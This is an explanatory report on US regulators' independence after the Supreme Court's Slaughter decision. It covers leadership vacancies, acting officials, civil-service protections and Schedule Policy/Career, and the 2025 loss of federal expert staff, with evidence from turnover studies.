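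The Court did not fully define "cause". It rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough, and Cook's view that the word covers only failings such as neglect and malfeasance. The threshold is "substantial" and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A president may not use a pretext to get a more agreeable replacement. The lower courts still have to establish the facts about Cook's mortgages. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted that Trump could try again to remove a governor.

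The majority upheld the protection itself on historical grounds. The founding generation had set up the First Bank of the United States, and later the Second, and kept both largely free of presidential control because it feared political manipulation of money. The Court regarded the Federal Reserve as their successor. The government had not disputed the point, but Justice Clarence Thomas raised it in dissent, and the majority answered him to avoid leaving the Federal Reserve's status in doubt.

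This exception is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in that case, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains the exception by placing the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. But the Federal Reserve can obtain civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and penalties were part of the reason the FTC counted as executive. History is the better explanation. The Congressional Research Service expects future courts to look for similar precedents from the founding era, which few regulators will have.

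### What survives, and what the courts still have to settle

*Slaughter* struck down the FTC's for-cause clause and left the rest of the statute alone. Fixed terms remain, but only as an upper limit on how long a member serves. Statutory professional qualifications still apply to new members. The party-balance rule still stops a president from filling all five seats with his own party, but it does not require him to fill the seats he empties. The Senate can still refuse a nominee. These rules govern who may join a commission, but they now do very little to keep members in office. Because a president can dismiss members faster than the Senate can confirm replacements, a commission may also have too few members to act.

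Lower courts will have to decide which other agencies *Slaughter* covers. Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the energy and consumer product regulators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already dismissed a commissioner in 2025. Specialised courts such as the Tax Court may be different, but the majority did not decide that question. The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, is contesting her removal, and the Supreme Court has let her stay in post for now without ruling on the merits. Companies may argue that a commission's earlier orders are invalid because its structure was unlawful.

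A body without binding powers might also be exempt from the rule. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. On that reasoning, Congress could perhaps protect the head of an evaluator that tests AI models and reports its findings to Congress, but not the head of a regulator that orders developers to stop. No court has ruled on such an evaluator, and the US AI centre would not currently qualify because it is a unit of the Commerce Department.

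### Can a president dismiss the experts?

Career officials below the commissioners hold most of a regulator's knowledge. To dismiss one of them for misconduct or poor work, an agency normally has to give 30 days' written notice with its reasons and let the employee reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate federal body.

That board has lost its independence. Trump removed one of its members, Cathy Harris, in 2025. That December, a federal appeals court held that he could do so even under *Humphrey's Executor*, and DLA Piper reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear a former member's appeal the day after *Slaughter*. A dismissed engineer can still appeal to the board, but the president can now dismiss the people who hear the case at will.

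The civil service statute also exempts posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from its protections. Governments had mostly applied this exemption to political appointees. In October 2020, Trump ordered agencies to apply it to career posts as well, in a new category called Schedule F. Biden cancelled the order in January 2021 before it had much effect, and in 2024 his administration issued a regulation that let career officials keep their protections if an agency moved their posts. Trump revived the plan on 20 January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career.

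The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the government's employment rules, published the final regulation in February 2026 and estimated that it would affect about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. The president decides which posts to move, and officials in those posts lose the normal dismissal procedure and the right to appeal to the board. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch cited the regulation as an example of how presidents can extend their control to the staff below an agency's leaders, and noted that it also covers independent agencies.

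Unions began suing soon after Trump signed the 2025 order. They argue that Congress meant the exception for political appointees and that a president cannot cancel protections people have already earned. The government relies on the exception's wording, which describes the post and not how its holder got it. It also argues that a new administration needs a practical way to dismiss officials who obstruct its policies, since the ordinary procedure is slow. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the regulation.

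The 2020 order could cover some technical staff at a regulator. It directed agencies to look for posts that involve drafting regulations or guidance, or that carry substantial discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. That probably excludes an inspector who checks safety cases against a published standard. But it could well include the person who drafts the standard for relief valves and the manager who decides when the agency will accept an exception, and staff in those roles are often the ones who know why an odd-looking rule exists.

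The 2025 order allows agencies to dismiss these officials for failing to implement the president's policies faithfully, though the officials need not support him personally. An engineer who reports that a valve is inadequate is not refusing to implement a policy, but if her managers claim she is, she cannot take the dispute to the board. The change could weaken the norm of reporting unwelcome findings even if the agency never dismisses anyone.

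*Slaughter* may eventually allow a president to dismiss officials below the rank of commissioner. The majority quoted James Madison's view that even the "lowest officers" should depend on the president, and Justice Sotomayor saw no obvious reason why that logic would apply only to commissioners. At the hearing, the government did not deny that it extends to officers below the top rank. An 1886 precedent, which the majority did not mention, still allows Congress to protect such officers from dismissal. The law firm Paul, Weiss considers the position of the wider federal workforce an open question.

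### Tenure under British ministers

British ministers appoint the chairs of many regulators for fixed terms, and the law limits the grounds for removing them early. At the Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers and enforces competition law, those grounds include incapacity and misbehaviour.

Marcus Bokkerink became the authority's chair in 2022 for a five-year term. He stepped down in January 2025, about six months after the Labour government took office. Ministers had been pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, and newspapers reported that ministers had forced him out because they were dissatisfied with the authority's contribution. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, replaced him on an interim basis. The chief executive, Sarah Cardell, stayed, so the same person continued to manage the authority day to day.

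Statutory tenure gives a chair some bargaining power and makes an open dismissal awkward for ministers. It offers much less protection to a chair who agrees to leave, and a regulator that needs ministers' support for its budget and future laws has reasons to avoid a dispute. Cook kept her seat because she refused to go and sued the president. Bokkerink left, so ministers never had to show that they had grounds to remove him.

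## When is a regulator's leader kept, and what happens while the post is empty?

A president who can dismiss the head of a regulator does not have to. Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden each reappointed a Federal Reserve chair first appointed by a president of the other party. But most agency heads leave when the presidency changes parties, and the new president often needs months to install a successor. Until then, an acting official runs the agency or, at a commission, the seat stays empty.

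### Four usual outcomes

Most leaders resign by custom at the end of an administration, when the president asks appointees without fixed terms for their resignations (Piper and Lewis 2022, *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*). For example, Andrew Wheeler, Trump's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), left on 20 January 2021, and Jane Nishida, a career official, ran the agency for seven weeks until Biden's choice took over. Such gaps are normal at the EPA. O'Connell (2020) found in *Actings*, a study of temporary agency leaders, that no departing EPA administrator since 1981 had stayed on while the Senate considered a successor.

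A new president usually promotes a sitting member of a commission to chair. Trump did this at the Federal Communications Commission on 20 January 2025 with Brendan Carr. Carr had been a commissioner since 2017 and a staff lawyer there before that, so he already knew the agency well. The outgoing chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, left the same day.

A president may also keep a leader the other party chose, as Obama did with Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve in 2010, or dismiss one. On 1 February 2025 Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, more than a year before Chopra's five-year term was due to end.

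### Reappointment at the Federal Reserve

The chair of the Federal Reserve serves a four-year term that does not line up with the president's, so recent presidents have worked with an inherited chair for at least a year before they had to choose. Carter picked Paul Volcker in 1979, and Reagan reappointed him in 1983, after Volcker's very high interest rates had brought inflation down but caused a deep recession. Clinton reappointed Alan Greenspan, originally Reagan's choice, in 1996 and 2000. Obama kept Ben Bernanke, whom George W. Bush had chosen, while the banks were still recovering from the 2008 crisis. Biden nominated Jerome Powell, Trump's choice, for a second term in November 2021.

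Janet Yellen, whom Obama had chosen to chair the Federal Reserve, did not get a second term, although unemployment and inflation were both low in 2017. Trump praised her work but said that a president likes to make his own mark. He gave the job to Jerome Powell, who had sat on the board with her since 2012 and had never voted against her. The change was about as smooth as a replacement can be, because Powell knew the staff and agreed with most of the policy.

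The 2026 succession was rougher. Trump had pressed Powell for months to cut interest rates but let him finish his term as chair. The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh by 54 votes to 45 on 13 May, two days before that term ended, with only one Democrat in favour (Axios, *Kevin Warsh confirmed to lead Federal Reserve*, 2026). Four years earlier it had confirmed Powell for a second term by 80 to 19. Roll Call reported that a Justice Department investigation into the cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's headquarters had temporarily held up Warsh's nomination.

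A Federal Reserve chair who loses the job can stay on the board, because the chair also holds a separate seat as a governor. Yellen resigned her seat, but Macias (2026) reported in *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed chair* that Powell would remain a governor. His successor, Warsh, could therefore still ask him why the board had made a particular decision. Warsh had been a governor from 2006 to 2011.

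### Fixed terms at the FDIC and the FAA

A regulator's leader can stay on under a new government despite poor relations with it, as Sheila Bair did. Bush chose her in 2006 for a five-year term as chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and closes failed banks. In December 2008, news reports said that Timothy Geithner, Obama's choice for Treasury secretary, wanted her out. They had argued over how to rescue the banks. But 140 banks failed in 2009, and Bair had strong supporters among Democrats in Congress. She stayed until her term ended in July 2011.

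The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. In 1994 Congress gave its administrator a five-year term but did not restrict the president's power to dismiss the administrator. Four administrators with this term have been in office when the White House changed parties. Two of them, Jane Garvey, appointed by Clinton, and Michael Huerta, appointed by Obama, served their full terms. Trump complained in February 2017 that the agency's head was not a pilot, but he left Huerta in place until his term ended in January 2018.

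The next two left early. Stephen Dickson, whom Trump chose in 2019, stayed for 14 months under Biden and resigned in March 2022, a little over halfway through his term, to spend more time with his family. The FAA then had no confirmed head for almost 19 months. Michael Whitaker, Biden's choice, took office in October 2023 and left on the day of Trump's second inauguration, with more than three and a half years left in his term. Elon Musk, a close Trump ally whose company SpaceX the FAA regulates, had publicly called for him to resign. Nine days after Whitaker left, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The vacancy was probably too short to have caused the crash, but it left the FAA without a confirmed head to lead its response. Trump named an acting head the next day.

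### What the retained leaders had in common

| Leader | What happened | Crisis at the time | Relations with the new administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcker | Reagan reappointed him in 1983 | Latin American debt crisis | Agreed on fighting inflation |
| Greenspan | Clinton reappointed him in 1996 and 2000 | None at home | Agreed on cutting the deficit |
| Bernanke | Obama reappointed him in 2010 | Banking crisis | Worked together on the bank rescue |
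| Yellen | Trump replaced her in 2018 | None | Trump liked her low interest rates |
| Powell | Biden reappointed him in 2022 | Pandemic and rising inflation | Agreed on the importance of jobs |
| Bair | Served out her term in 2011 | Banking crisis | Disputes with the Treasury |
| Huerta | Served out his term in 2018 | None | Trump wanted a pilot |
| Dickson | Resigned in 2022 | Pandemic | No open conflict |
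| Whitaker | Left in January 2025 | Quality problems at Boeing | Musk wanted him out |

All nine leaders had fixed terms, including the three who did not stay, so a term alone cannot explain who was kept. A term gives a president a reason to wait, because he knows when the post will come free. A crisis makes a change at the top riskier, which probably helped Bernanke and Bair, but Greenspan and Huerta stayed in calm times. A reputation in the markets also makes a leader riskier to replace, because investors may panic, but Yellen had that reputation and still lost her job. Agreement on policy seems to help, though Bair stayed without much of it and Yellen was replaced despite it.

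Nine well-known cases are too few to show which of at least four possible causes mattered most. Trump was president in both cases where a Federal Reserve chair wasn't reappointed, so the president may matter more than anything about the leader. Some leaders also choose to leave, and outsiders rarely learn whether a resignation was entirely voluntary.

Larger studies mostly examine how long a president's own appointees stay instead. Krause and Byers (2023), in *Proponents, Caretakers, and the Dynamics of Administrative Leadership Turnover*, examined 860 appointments to at-will leadership posts in 41 federal agencies and subagencies, from Carter's presidency to George W. Bush's. They distinguished "proponents", loyal appointees at agencies that matter to the president's agenda, from "caretakers", loyal appointees at agencies that don't. More loyal proponents tended to serve longer, while more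 loyal caretakers tended to leave sooner. Krause and Byers argue that loyalists want to advance the president's programme and have little chance to do so at an agency outside it. If the pattern holds for regulators, one that the president cares little about will have to teach new leaders its work more often.

### Who may act, and for how long

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs most temporary appointments to posts that need Senate confirmation. By default, the "first assistant", usually the deputy, takes over. The president can instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

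An acting official may normally serve for 210 days. The limit is 300 days if the post is empty when a new president takes office or falls vacant in the next 60 days. The official may also stay while the Senate considers a first or second nominee, and a new 210-day period starts if either nomination fails. O'Connell calculated that someone who started on inauguration day could lawfully serve for more than two and a half years.

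Once the time runs out, nobody may hold the acting title until the president sends the Senate a nomination. The agency can usually delegate most of the duties to another official, who does the work without the title. If someone unlawfully stays in the acting role, a court can rule that certain decisions they make have no force. Some agencies have their own rules. The FAA's deputy administrator can serve as acting administrator with no time limit, and Daniel Elwell did so for 19 months in 2018 and 2019, through the crisis over the safety of Boeing's 737 Max. The Act sets no deadline for posts that don't need Senate confirmation, such as the head of the US AI centre.

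### Why a commission can stop working

The Act does not cover members of commissions. This makes some sense, because the remaining members can usually carry on, and a president who could install temporary commissioners could create a majority without Senate confirmation. As a partial substitute, Congress allows members of the Federal Trade Commission to stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives, and members of the Securities and Exchange Commission to stay until the end of the next session of Congress.

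These rules do not help if members resign or if the president dismisses them, as he now can after *Slaughter*. A commission may then lose its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make decisions. In January 2017 Trump promoted one member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to acting chair. The previous chair resigned from the commission, leaving two of its five seats filled, one short of a quorum. For six months the commission could not approve major gas pipelines, although it had delegated some routine decisions to its staff before the quorum lapsed.

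Other bodies have gone longer without a quorum. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in August 2019 and could not start audits, make rules or fine anyone. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. Its staff stayed on and kept drafting decisions that nobody had the authority to issue. Losing a quorum therefore does not erase an agency's knowledge, but it prevents the agency from using much of it.

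### How long posts stay empty

The Senate took about twice as long to confirm nominees in 2023 as in the 1980s, according to research cited by Richardson, Piper and Lewis in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (2025). The Partnership for Public Service's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) reported that at any given time, 30% or more of the leadership jobs in cabinet departments have no confirmed holder. O'Connell checked 301 such jobs on one day in April 2019 and found confirmed officials in 64%, acting officials in 13% and neither in the rest.

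In autumn 2025 the Senate began confirming large groups of nominees below cabinet level in single votes. This shortens the wait for a vote, but the president still has to find candidates and committees still have to question them. The FAA had no confirmed administrator for nearly six months, from Whitaker's departure until July 2025. At the Federal Reserve, the search for a new chair began in the summer of 2025, and Warsh took the oath on 22 May 2026. The long search did little harm because Powell still had a term to finish.

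### Do vacancies hurt an agency's work?

The answer in the two main studies is yes, by a modest amount. Both use a 2020 survey sent to 16,232 political appointees and senior career managers, about 9% of whom completed it. For each of 77 agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation, Piper and Lewis averaged executives' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how well their own agency carried out its mission. They then counted the months since January 2017 that each agency had gone without a confirmed head. The average was 17 months out of a possible 42.

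Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. Agencies that had no confirmed head for all 42 months scored 0.25 to 0.46 points lower, and the upper figure is close to one standard deviation, a common measure of how much agencies differ from each other. The number of leadership changes had no clear effect. An agency can have a long vacancy without high turnover. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, had a single acting leader throughout Trump's first term.

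Executives may flatter their own agencies, so Richardson and colleagues used ratings by outsiders. They asked executives to name the three agencies they worked with most and to rate those and two others. The researchers adjusted the resulting 4,555 ratings for how harshly each person rated, then used them to score 142 agencies. Scores ran from −1.96 to 1.41. A year of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, and 42 months with a score about 0.5 lower, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. The result held when they left out the agencies on which Republican and Democratic raters disagreed. Most of the decline came early in a vacancy, perhaps because staff and outsiders come to treat a long-serving acting head as the real one.

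Neither study can show that the vacancies caused the low ratings. Both look at agencies at one point in one presidency, and a president may be slow to fill posts at agencies that are already struggling. Piper and Lewis tested whether the skill of an agency's staff in 2014 predicted later vacancies, and found no clear link. The studies also share a survey and two authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. A rating of overall performance also would not show whether inspectors still know where a plant's operator measures corrosion.

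Staff skill seems to matter at least as much to an agency's performance as a vacancy at the top. In Piper and Lewis's fullest model, an agency whose staff scored one standard deviation higher for skill in 2014 had a performance rating about 0.20 points higher in 2020, which is roughly what an agency would lose from 20 months without a confirmed head.

### What an acting head leaves undone

Richardson and colleagues illustrate the likely mechanism with the Office of Personnel Management, which processes federal employees' retirement claims. Staff do this by hand and have had a backlog for years. Kathleen McGettigan, a career executive with long experience at the agency, led it from January to June 2021. Automating the claims would have taken years and the cooperation of hundreds of other agencies, so she could not finish the job. Her staff knew that the next director might drop it, and outsiders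 had little reason to commit money or effort before they knew who that director would be.

Piper and Lewis found some support for this account. Where vacancies lasted longer, executives reported less investment in the agency's future, lower satisfaction, and less effort by political appointees and congressional committees to get the agency what it needed. They did not report a clear drop in urgency. This suggests people went on doing their daily work while long-term projects waited. At the safety regulator from the earlier example, an acting head would probably keep inspections on schedule but put off replacing the records system that makes old safety cases hard to find.

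Some acting heads do change things, especially when the president picks them to do so. In November 2017 the departing director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau named a deputy to succeed him temporarily, but Trump named his own budget director, Mick Mulvaney. Both turned up for work as acting director, and Mulvaney prevailed. After Chopra's dismissal in 2025, Trump again gave the bureau to his budget director, now Russell Vought, who within days ordered its staff to stop most of their work. Even the first assistant may be a newcomer. Thomas Berry, a legal scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, described how Biden's administration placed new appointees in first-assistant jobs, from which they automatically became acting officials.

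### When a career official takes over

A career official who becomes acting head brings knowledge that almost no outsider has. O'Connell counted 16 acting general counsels at the EPA between 1983 and January 2020. Ten came from the career staff, and most of the 16 had been the legal office's principal deputy. One, Gerald Yamada, filled in three times. An office like this can change its political leader without losing track of its court cases, because the same deputy knows them before, during and after the vacancy.

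O'Connell also interviewed 19 former acting officials, and most told her they had not hesitated to carry out their duties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed acting inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. All but one said their temporary status had not affected the office's ability to plan and do its work, but almost a quarter of their employees saw a negative effect. Acting leaders are not the best judges of their own performance, so the employees' answers deserve some weight.

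The trouble may come more from the appointment being temporary than from the leader being a career official. Piper and Lewis cite earlier research in which programmes run by career managers did better than comparable ones run by political appointees. A career official with a permanent appointment can plan years ahead and reward staff for joining a difficult project, but one serving as acting head has to assume that a successor could arrive within months.

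## How many experts leave, and does the work suffer?

Most career officials stay when a president of the other party takes office. Between 1989 and 2009, one or two more senior executives in every hundred left in the first year of a new administration than usual, and the difference was even smaller among the staff below them. Departures in 2025 were far higher. It is harder to establish whether the work gets worse when people leave, and the best studies are of schools and government contracts.

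### Who left after earlier elections

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) followed the careers of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They excluded political appointees, the military departments and some secret or sensitive jobs. They counted people as leaving in the last year they appeared in the records, so the figures combine resignations, retirements and dismissals.

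They also used a survey to identify which agencies each president was likely to want to change. In it, experts on the federal government rated agencies as liberal, conservative or neither. An agency was "mismatched" if the experts clearly rated it liberal and the president was a Republican, or clearly rated it conservative and the president was a Democrat. The label describes the agency's mission, so under a Republican president it applies to everyone at the EPA, including conservative employees.

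| Career staff | Average share leaving each year | Extra departures at a mismatched agency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.2% | 0.4 points |
| Grades 13–15, the top of the ordinary pay scale | 4.4% | 0.1 points |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | 0.3 points |
| Senior career executives | 8.0% | 0.5 points |

The estimates in the right-hand column allow for age, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment, among other things.

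A change of president alone also prompts some senior career executives to leave. About 7.7% of them leave in a normal year and 9.3% in the first year of a new administration, or about 110 extra departures from a group of 7,000. Employees in grades 13 to 15 were slightly less likely than usual to leave in that first year. This effect was strongest in grade 15, one step below the executives, so Bolton and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for the jobs their bosses had vacated.

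A mismatch affected departures most in a president's first three years. In the third year, a senior executive at a mismatched agency was 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than one at another agency. The difference then faded, and it reversed in a second term, perhaps because the executives who disagreed most had already left.

Bolton and colleagues estimated how these effects add up over three years. In the calmest case, where an agency suits the president, is high on his agenda and is not going through a handover, 19.75% of senior executives would leave. In the worst case, where the agency does not suit the president, he rarely mentions it and a handover takes place, 25.85% would leave.

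Six extra departures per hundred is a modest loss. A new president affects executives' departures in a year about as much as a five-point fall in local unemployment does. But the losses come at a bad time, because the executives who could explain the agency to its new leaders are most likely to leave while the posts above them are vacant or held by newcomers. The records also cannot show whether the people who left were good at their jobs.

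Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about the rest of the staff. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations to identify individual officials' parties. Political appointees changed with the presidency, but the civil service showed almost no political cycle.

More officials also consider leaving than actually leave. After the 2016 election, one in four federal employees said in a survey that they were at least considering it, according to Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year*. BuzzFeed News' *Trump’s Election Didn’t Spark An Immediate Exodus From The Federal Government* estimated that 2.2% of full-time staff left between late December 2016 and late March 2017. That was higher than in the early years of the two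 previous presidencies, but not a mass exodus.

### What four years of departures do to a team

If a regulator with 100 experts loses 6.5% of them each year, about 76 remain after four years (100 × 0.935⁴). Government Executive reported a yearly loss of 6.5% for all staff at mismatched agencies and 10.2% for their senior executives. These figures come from an earlier version of the study by Bolton and colleagues, and press accounts differ slightly. Vanderbilt University's *‘Liberal’ government agencies will lose more managers in the age of Trump* gives 6.6% for all staff, which also leaves about 76.

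If 10.2% leave each year, 65 of the 100 experts remain after four years. This slightly underestimates how many stay, because the effect of a mismatch fades after the third year. If 30% left each year, an illustrative rate, only 24 would remain.

Filling every vacant post keeps up the regulator's headcount but doesn't restore its experience. Suppose the regulator always has 100 experts, the original ones each start with 12 years in the job, replacements start with none, and both groups leave at the same rate. The experts' average experience then changes as follows.

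| Leaving each year | Original experts left after four years | Average experience after four years | Chance that two given experts have both gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 76 | 12.8 years | 6% |
| 10.2% | 65 | 11.2 years | 12% |
| 30% | 24 | 5.4 years | 58% |

At 6.5% annual turnover, the team becomes slightly more experienced, because those who stay gain experience faster than departures remove it. A regulator can therefore get better at its work despite ordinary turnover. At 30%, three-quarters of the staff have arrived within the past four years. They may be cleverer than the people they replaced and better trained in modern methods, but they weren't there when the regulator accepted the relief valve below the usual standard. They also have fewer people to learn from. Three newcomers who share one busy veteran will learn what to look for in a safety case much more slowly than one newcomer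 who works beside three veterans.

The right-hand column matters when only two people understand something, such as how to read a certain kind of test result. Its figures hold only if each person decides independently whether to leave. But one reorganisation may push out both, so the true risk is probably higher.

### The departures of 2025

The second Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. According to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026), 348,219 people left in 2025, 80.8% more than in 2024, while new hires fell by more than half. About 15 people left for every 100 on staff at the start of the year, compared with between eight and nine the year before.

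Other counts range from about 317,000 to 387,000, depending on the dates and on whether they include temporary staff and people who moved between agencies. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, counted only permanent employees who left the government altogether and found about 317,000, more than twice the usual number.

Few of these people lost their jobs in a layoff. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) collected figures from 22 large agencies, which reported 377,722 departures:

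| How people left | Share of departures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resignation or retirement | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 34.0% |
| Dismissal or removal, including the end of temporary jobs | 10.5% |
| Early retirement because of a layoff or reorganisation | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during a probationary or trial period | 1.8% |
| Layoff | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement to avoid dismissal or demotion | 0.6% |
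| Other, including death and transfer | 3.0% |

The government's estimate of layoffs was higher. In December 2025, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said that 17,000 of 317,000 departures, or about 5%, were layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). On either count, resignations and retirements far outnumbered layoffs.

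Under the deferred resignation programme, people who agreed to leave by 30 September 2025 received full pay and benefits while on leave until then. Those close to retirement could sometimes stay on the payroll until the end of the year. This was generous to the employees but bad for institutional memory, because experts were on leave during the notice period they could normally have used to show a colleague how to do their work.

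The official categories probably understate the pressure people were under. An agency can order a senior executive to move to another city with 60 days' notice, and can remove one who refuses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). In the first Trump administration, the Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City after they published reports that did not fully support its policies. Over half of their staff chose not to go. The agencies lost expertise without having to lay those people off.

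But many of those who left in 2025 would have left anyway. About 193,000 people left in 2024, before the handover, so the number of extra departures is probably closer to 156,000 than to the 2025 total of 348,000. Some who took deferred resignation had probably been planning to retire.

### Which ranks and specialists left

The cuts fell hardest on the most and least experienced staff. The number of senior career executives fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, the lowest since at least 1998, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. That is a net fall of 28% in a year, after any promotions into the group. One part of the government therefore roughly reached the illustrative 30% rate in the four-year example, though only for a single year.

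Pew Research Center found that the share of the workforce with less than two years of experience fell from 16.2% to 10.3%. Many of these employees were on probation and had few protections against dismissal, and the hiring freeze stopped agencies from replacing them. A regulator in this position loses both the managers who remember past decisions and some of the recruits who would have learned from them.

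In 2025, the U.S. government lost 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health, according to an analysis by the magazine *Science* reported in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. That was 14% of all such employees. At 14 research agencies, 11 of these experts left for each one hired, according to Stand Up For Science (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the cuts and cites the same analysis.

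Specialists left in different ways across the government. MeriTalk, using OPM data, reported that more than 17,000 people in information technology and telecommunications jobs left in 2025. Only 435 of them were laid off, while 8,910 took deferred resignation. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the science agency that houses the US AI centre, more than 700 people left but only about 80 took deferred resignation, according to APS News (2026). Haddad found that the health department lost about 35% of its management analysts, mostly through layoffs and retirements.

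Regulators lost staff at least as fast as the government as a whole. Pew Research Center's figures include four of them:

| Regulator | Staff in December 2024 | Staff in December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 16,990 | 14,661 | −13.7% |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 6,559 | 5,626 | −14.2% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 4,866 | 3,992 | −18.0% |
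| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1,752 | 1,248 | −28.8% |

Even these totals depend on the date of the count. GAO counted only 12,956 people on the EPA's payroll on 10 January 2026, a fall of 23.7%. The count was probably this low because many deferred resignations took effect around the New Year. GAO put the fall at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at 14.7%.

Haddad found that departures were back to about the usual rate from January to August 2026, although government attorneys were still quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. Hiring was about a quarter below normal and very uneven. The government hired one food inspector in those eight months, compared with nearly 300 in a typical year.

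By then, agencies had refilled about 20,600 of the posts vacated through deferred resignation, according to an analysis reported in Newhouse (2026), *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM disputed the findings and said they also showed that agencies had not replaced around 85% of those who left. In September 2026, OPM's *Workforce Changes* put the net loss since the inauguration at 258,108 people, though some defence figures were incomplete.

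### Whom do leaders dismiss when protections go?

The 2026 regulation that lets a president remove job protections from some career officials is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. In an earlier case, Mississippi temporarily exempted five agencies from its civil service rules between 2014 and 2020, which made their staff much easier to dismiss. In *Partisan Departures from the Administrative States*, Goehring (2024) combined the state's personnel records with voter records to see who left.

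In the first six months after Mississippi changed its rules, the dismissal rate was an estimated 5 to 10 percentage points higher, depending on the agency, than it would have been under the old ones. Democratic officials were no more likely to leave than Republican ones, even though the state had a Republican government. The longest-serving officials were the most likely to leave.

Goehring attributes the dismissals to new leaders wanting to get rid of people attached to the old ways of working. Most of the exemptions followed scandals or serious failures, so some of these dismissals may have improved the agencies. He also expects more political targeting in Washington, where relations between Republican leaders and career staff are worse. Still, checking only whether officials of one party have left can miss damage from a handover. Long-serving staff hold most of the tacit knowledge, and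 a leader who wants to change how an agency works has a reason to remove them whatever their politics.

### Why officials may stop learning

A regulator can also lose expertise while keeping all its staff. Learning details such as where a plant's operator measures corrosion takes effort, and the regulator rarely rewards that effort directly. In 2007 the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty published a formal model of when officials will make that effort. In the model, officials who care about policy acquire expertise only if they expect to keep their jobs and to have some say in what the agency decides. Officials who don't care about policy have little reason to acquire it.

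In an example with invented numbers, an inspector needs 10 points of effort to learn to judge corrosion data. Each year that her managers act on her advice, her knowledge improves the regulator's decisions by an amount she values at 4 points. She expects to stay for six years and thinks her managers will act on her advice in half of them. Her expected gain is 4 × 6 × 0.5 = 12 points, which is more than the effort required, so she learns the subject.

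Then a new government takes office. If she now expects to stay for only four years, her gain falls to 8 points. If she still expects to stay for six but thinks her managers will listen only a quarter of the time, it falls to 6. In either case, the effort is no longer worth it. She stays in her job, does everything in her job description and appears in the staff figures as before, but in five years the regulator will not have an expert on corrosion.

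Bolton and colleagues explain departures with similar factors. In their account, an official weighs her pay against the gap between the agency's policy and her own views, and she can use her influence to narrow that gap. A new government can therefore make the job less attractive by changing the policy, excluding her from decisions, or both. She may then leave, or stay and learn less.

In the model, elected leaders have to offer secure jobs and real influence to get experts, and some officials will use that influence to pursue policies that voters have just rejected. A government that takes the influence back may end up with officials who are more obedient but know less. However, an inspector who hopes to work in industry may study corrosion even without these incentives, because plant operators will pay for the knowledge. The regulator is then likely to lose her soon after she has learned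 it.

Mark Richardson, who also led the 2025 study of vacancies, tested these ideas with survey data on federal executives and found broad support for them. Executives who saw political appointees taking influence away from career staff were more inclined to leave and less inclined to invest in expertise. The evidence on effort is useful because personnel records cannot measure effort. The evidence on leaving deserves more caution, because many people considered leaving after the 2016 election but few left right away.

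### Test scores after close elections in Brazil

Simply comparing governments that changed hands with those that didn't cannot show whether turnover harms the work, because voters are more likely to throw out a government whose services are already getting worse. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) addressed this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing Brazilian towns where the ruling party barely lost the election for mayor with towns where it barely won. The winner of such a close election is nearly a matter of chance, so the two groups of towns should be alike in other respects.

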